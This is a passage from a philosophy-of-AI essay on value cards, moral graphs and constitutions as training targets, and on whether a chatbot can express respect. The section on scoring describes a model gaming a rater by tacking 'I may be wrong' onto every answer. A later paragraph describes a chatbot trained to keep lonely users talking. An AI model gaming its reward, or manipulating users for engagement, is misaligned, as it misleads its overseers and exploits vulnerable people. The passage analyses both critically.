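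Their programme is still mostly theoretical, as they admit. Klingefjord and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they were training a model on a new, larger moral graph. The 2025 paper still lists as an open question whether values collected this way can reliably guide an AI system as users would want.

AI companies already train models on another kind of description, a written constitution. In the original method, a language model compares pairs of answers using principles from the constitution, and developers train on the results. In *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, a talk with the same title as the paper, Klingefjord (2024) criticizes an early constitution for Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Under one principle, the model picks the answer that most encourages "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". He objects that people have different ideas of freedom, and that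 it is unclear when or how the principle applies. Edelman and colleagues give the example of a student who asks for the answers to a take-home exam. An instruction to be helpful could support giving her the answers, refusing, or explaining the ideas behind the questions.

These objections are good ones against a list of slogans but weaker against a text that includes reasons. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude relies on the model's judgment to weigh values against one another. Such a text can include the point that the student should get an explanation because she is taking the course to learn and her teacher trusts her to do her own work. A values card has no place for that justification. Cards are also text, and a model has to interpret their "precise phrasings" much as it has to interpret "helpful".

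A developer's constitution has a different weakness by Anderson's standards, because the developer decides what goes into it, so the people it affects don't take part as equals. The moral graph does better on this, although its participants never respond to one another's reasons.

Training on a constitution probably changes a model's behaviour, since the text shapes the verdicts that developers train on. It is harder to show that the *reasons* in the text make a difference. Klingefjord and colleagues compare cards with constitutional principles in a conversation about a child who doesn't want to take Ritalin, and conclude that the cards give clearer guidance. But they tested the cards on GPT-4 and the principles on Claude 2.1, and they put the cards in GPT-4's instructions rather than training it on them.

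A better test would be to train two copies of a model on different texts. Both texts would advise the woman to keep her bracelet, one because of the friendship and the other because of the promise. The researchers would then tell both copies that the friendship is over but the promise still stands. If only the copy trained on the friendship text now tells her she can sell the bracelet, the reasons in the texts have affected what the models learned.

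### Turning a description into a score

Whichever description developers use, they still have to turn it into a score that training can raise or lower. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest identifying the context of a conversation, looking up the highest-ranked card for it, and having people or a language model rate how well each answer follows the card. A reward model can then learn from the ratings.

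The cards still help, because a rater can apply a card's stated reason to cases its author never saw. If Farah writes on her card that raters should consider whether the friendship continues, a language model can label the story about the quarrel without asking her. Critics can also read a card and object to it, which is harder to do with a million unexplained choices.

But a model may learn to please the rater without attending to what the card describes. One card about honesty lists the humility that comes from acknowledging the limits of one's understanding. A model could score well on it by adding "I may be wrong" to every answer, even to simple factual questions such as what the capital of France is. Klingefjord and colleagues hope that tying each value to a context will stop a system from taking that value too far, but they accept that a system could still do so within the context.

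People may also describe themselves too kindly. Greg might tell an interviewer that he thinks of his friend whenever he sees the bracelet, because that sounds better than saying he checks its price. Edelman concedes that his method needs people to be introspective and articulate, and that their answers are hard to verify. He suggests asking for recent examples. Someone who looks for chances to be open with people should remember several, including some she didn't take. But a fluent liar could invent examples, and an honest person with a poor memory might fail to recall them.

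Choices provide a better check. If Greg says he cares about the friendship, but he would keep the bracelet after a quarrel and sell it when the price falls, his choices don't match his description. Developers therefore have good reason to collect both descriptions and choices. When the two conflict, developers still have to decide which to train on, because Greg may be sincerely describing an ideal he fails to live up to. Anderson would probably favour the ideal, provided he could defend it to other people, since she thinks people should reform attitudes they can't endorse.

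### Whether a system without attitudes can express respect

Even if the training works, and a chatbot tells its users the truth, keeps their secrets and accepts their decisions, it may not respect them. If it has no states of mind, Anderson and Pildes would say that its good conduct doesn't express respect, just as the wind doesn't express disregard when it blows bottles onto a lawn.

The people who make the chatbot do have attitudes, and they can express them through it. A company may show respect for its users by training the chatbot to admit when it is unsure, as a shopkeeper may by labelling prices clearly. On Anderson and Pildes's account of groups, no particular engineer needs to feel respect, as long as the staff are jointly committed to treating users respectfully. But if a company trains its chatbot to keep lonely people talking so that they will renew their subscriptions, it treats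 them with contempt, however politely the chatbot writes.

Whether a chatbot could have an attitude of its own depends partly on the mode of valuing. Darwall's recognition respect concerns only how one deliberates. If what a chatbot does counts as deliberating, and what it will do is reliably limited by the user's right to decide, it might have this kind of respect without feeling anything. Respect in Anderson's sense also involves emotion, as does love, and there is no agreed way to tell whether a language model has emotions. Its words are poor evidence, because a model can learn from a card to write as if it minded.

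A person who respects Lena will notice a new way of humiliating her that no card mentions, but a chatbot that has learned only the listed cues may miss it. Better training could narrow this gap, perhaps until nobody could find a case where the chatbot treats people worse than a respectful person would.

Even then, a user might feel that something was missing, as Tom would if he learned that Ruth had come to the hospital for her £200. But Ruth let Tom believe she had come as a friend. A chatbot that gives honest advice about a broken hip, without claiming to be fond of anyone, hasn't misled its user about why it is there. If it falsely tells her that it loves her, it has broken one of the norms of respect it was supposed to follow.
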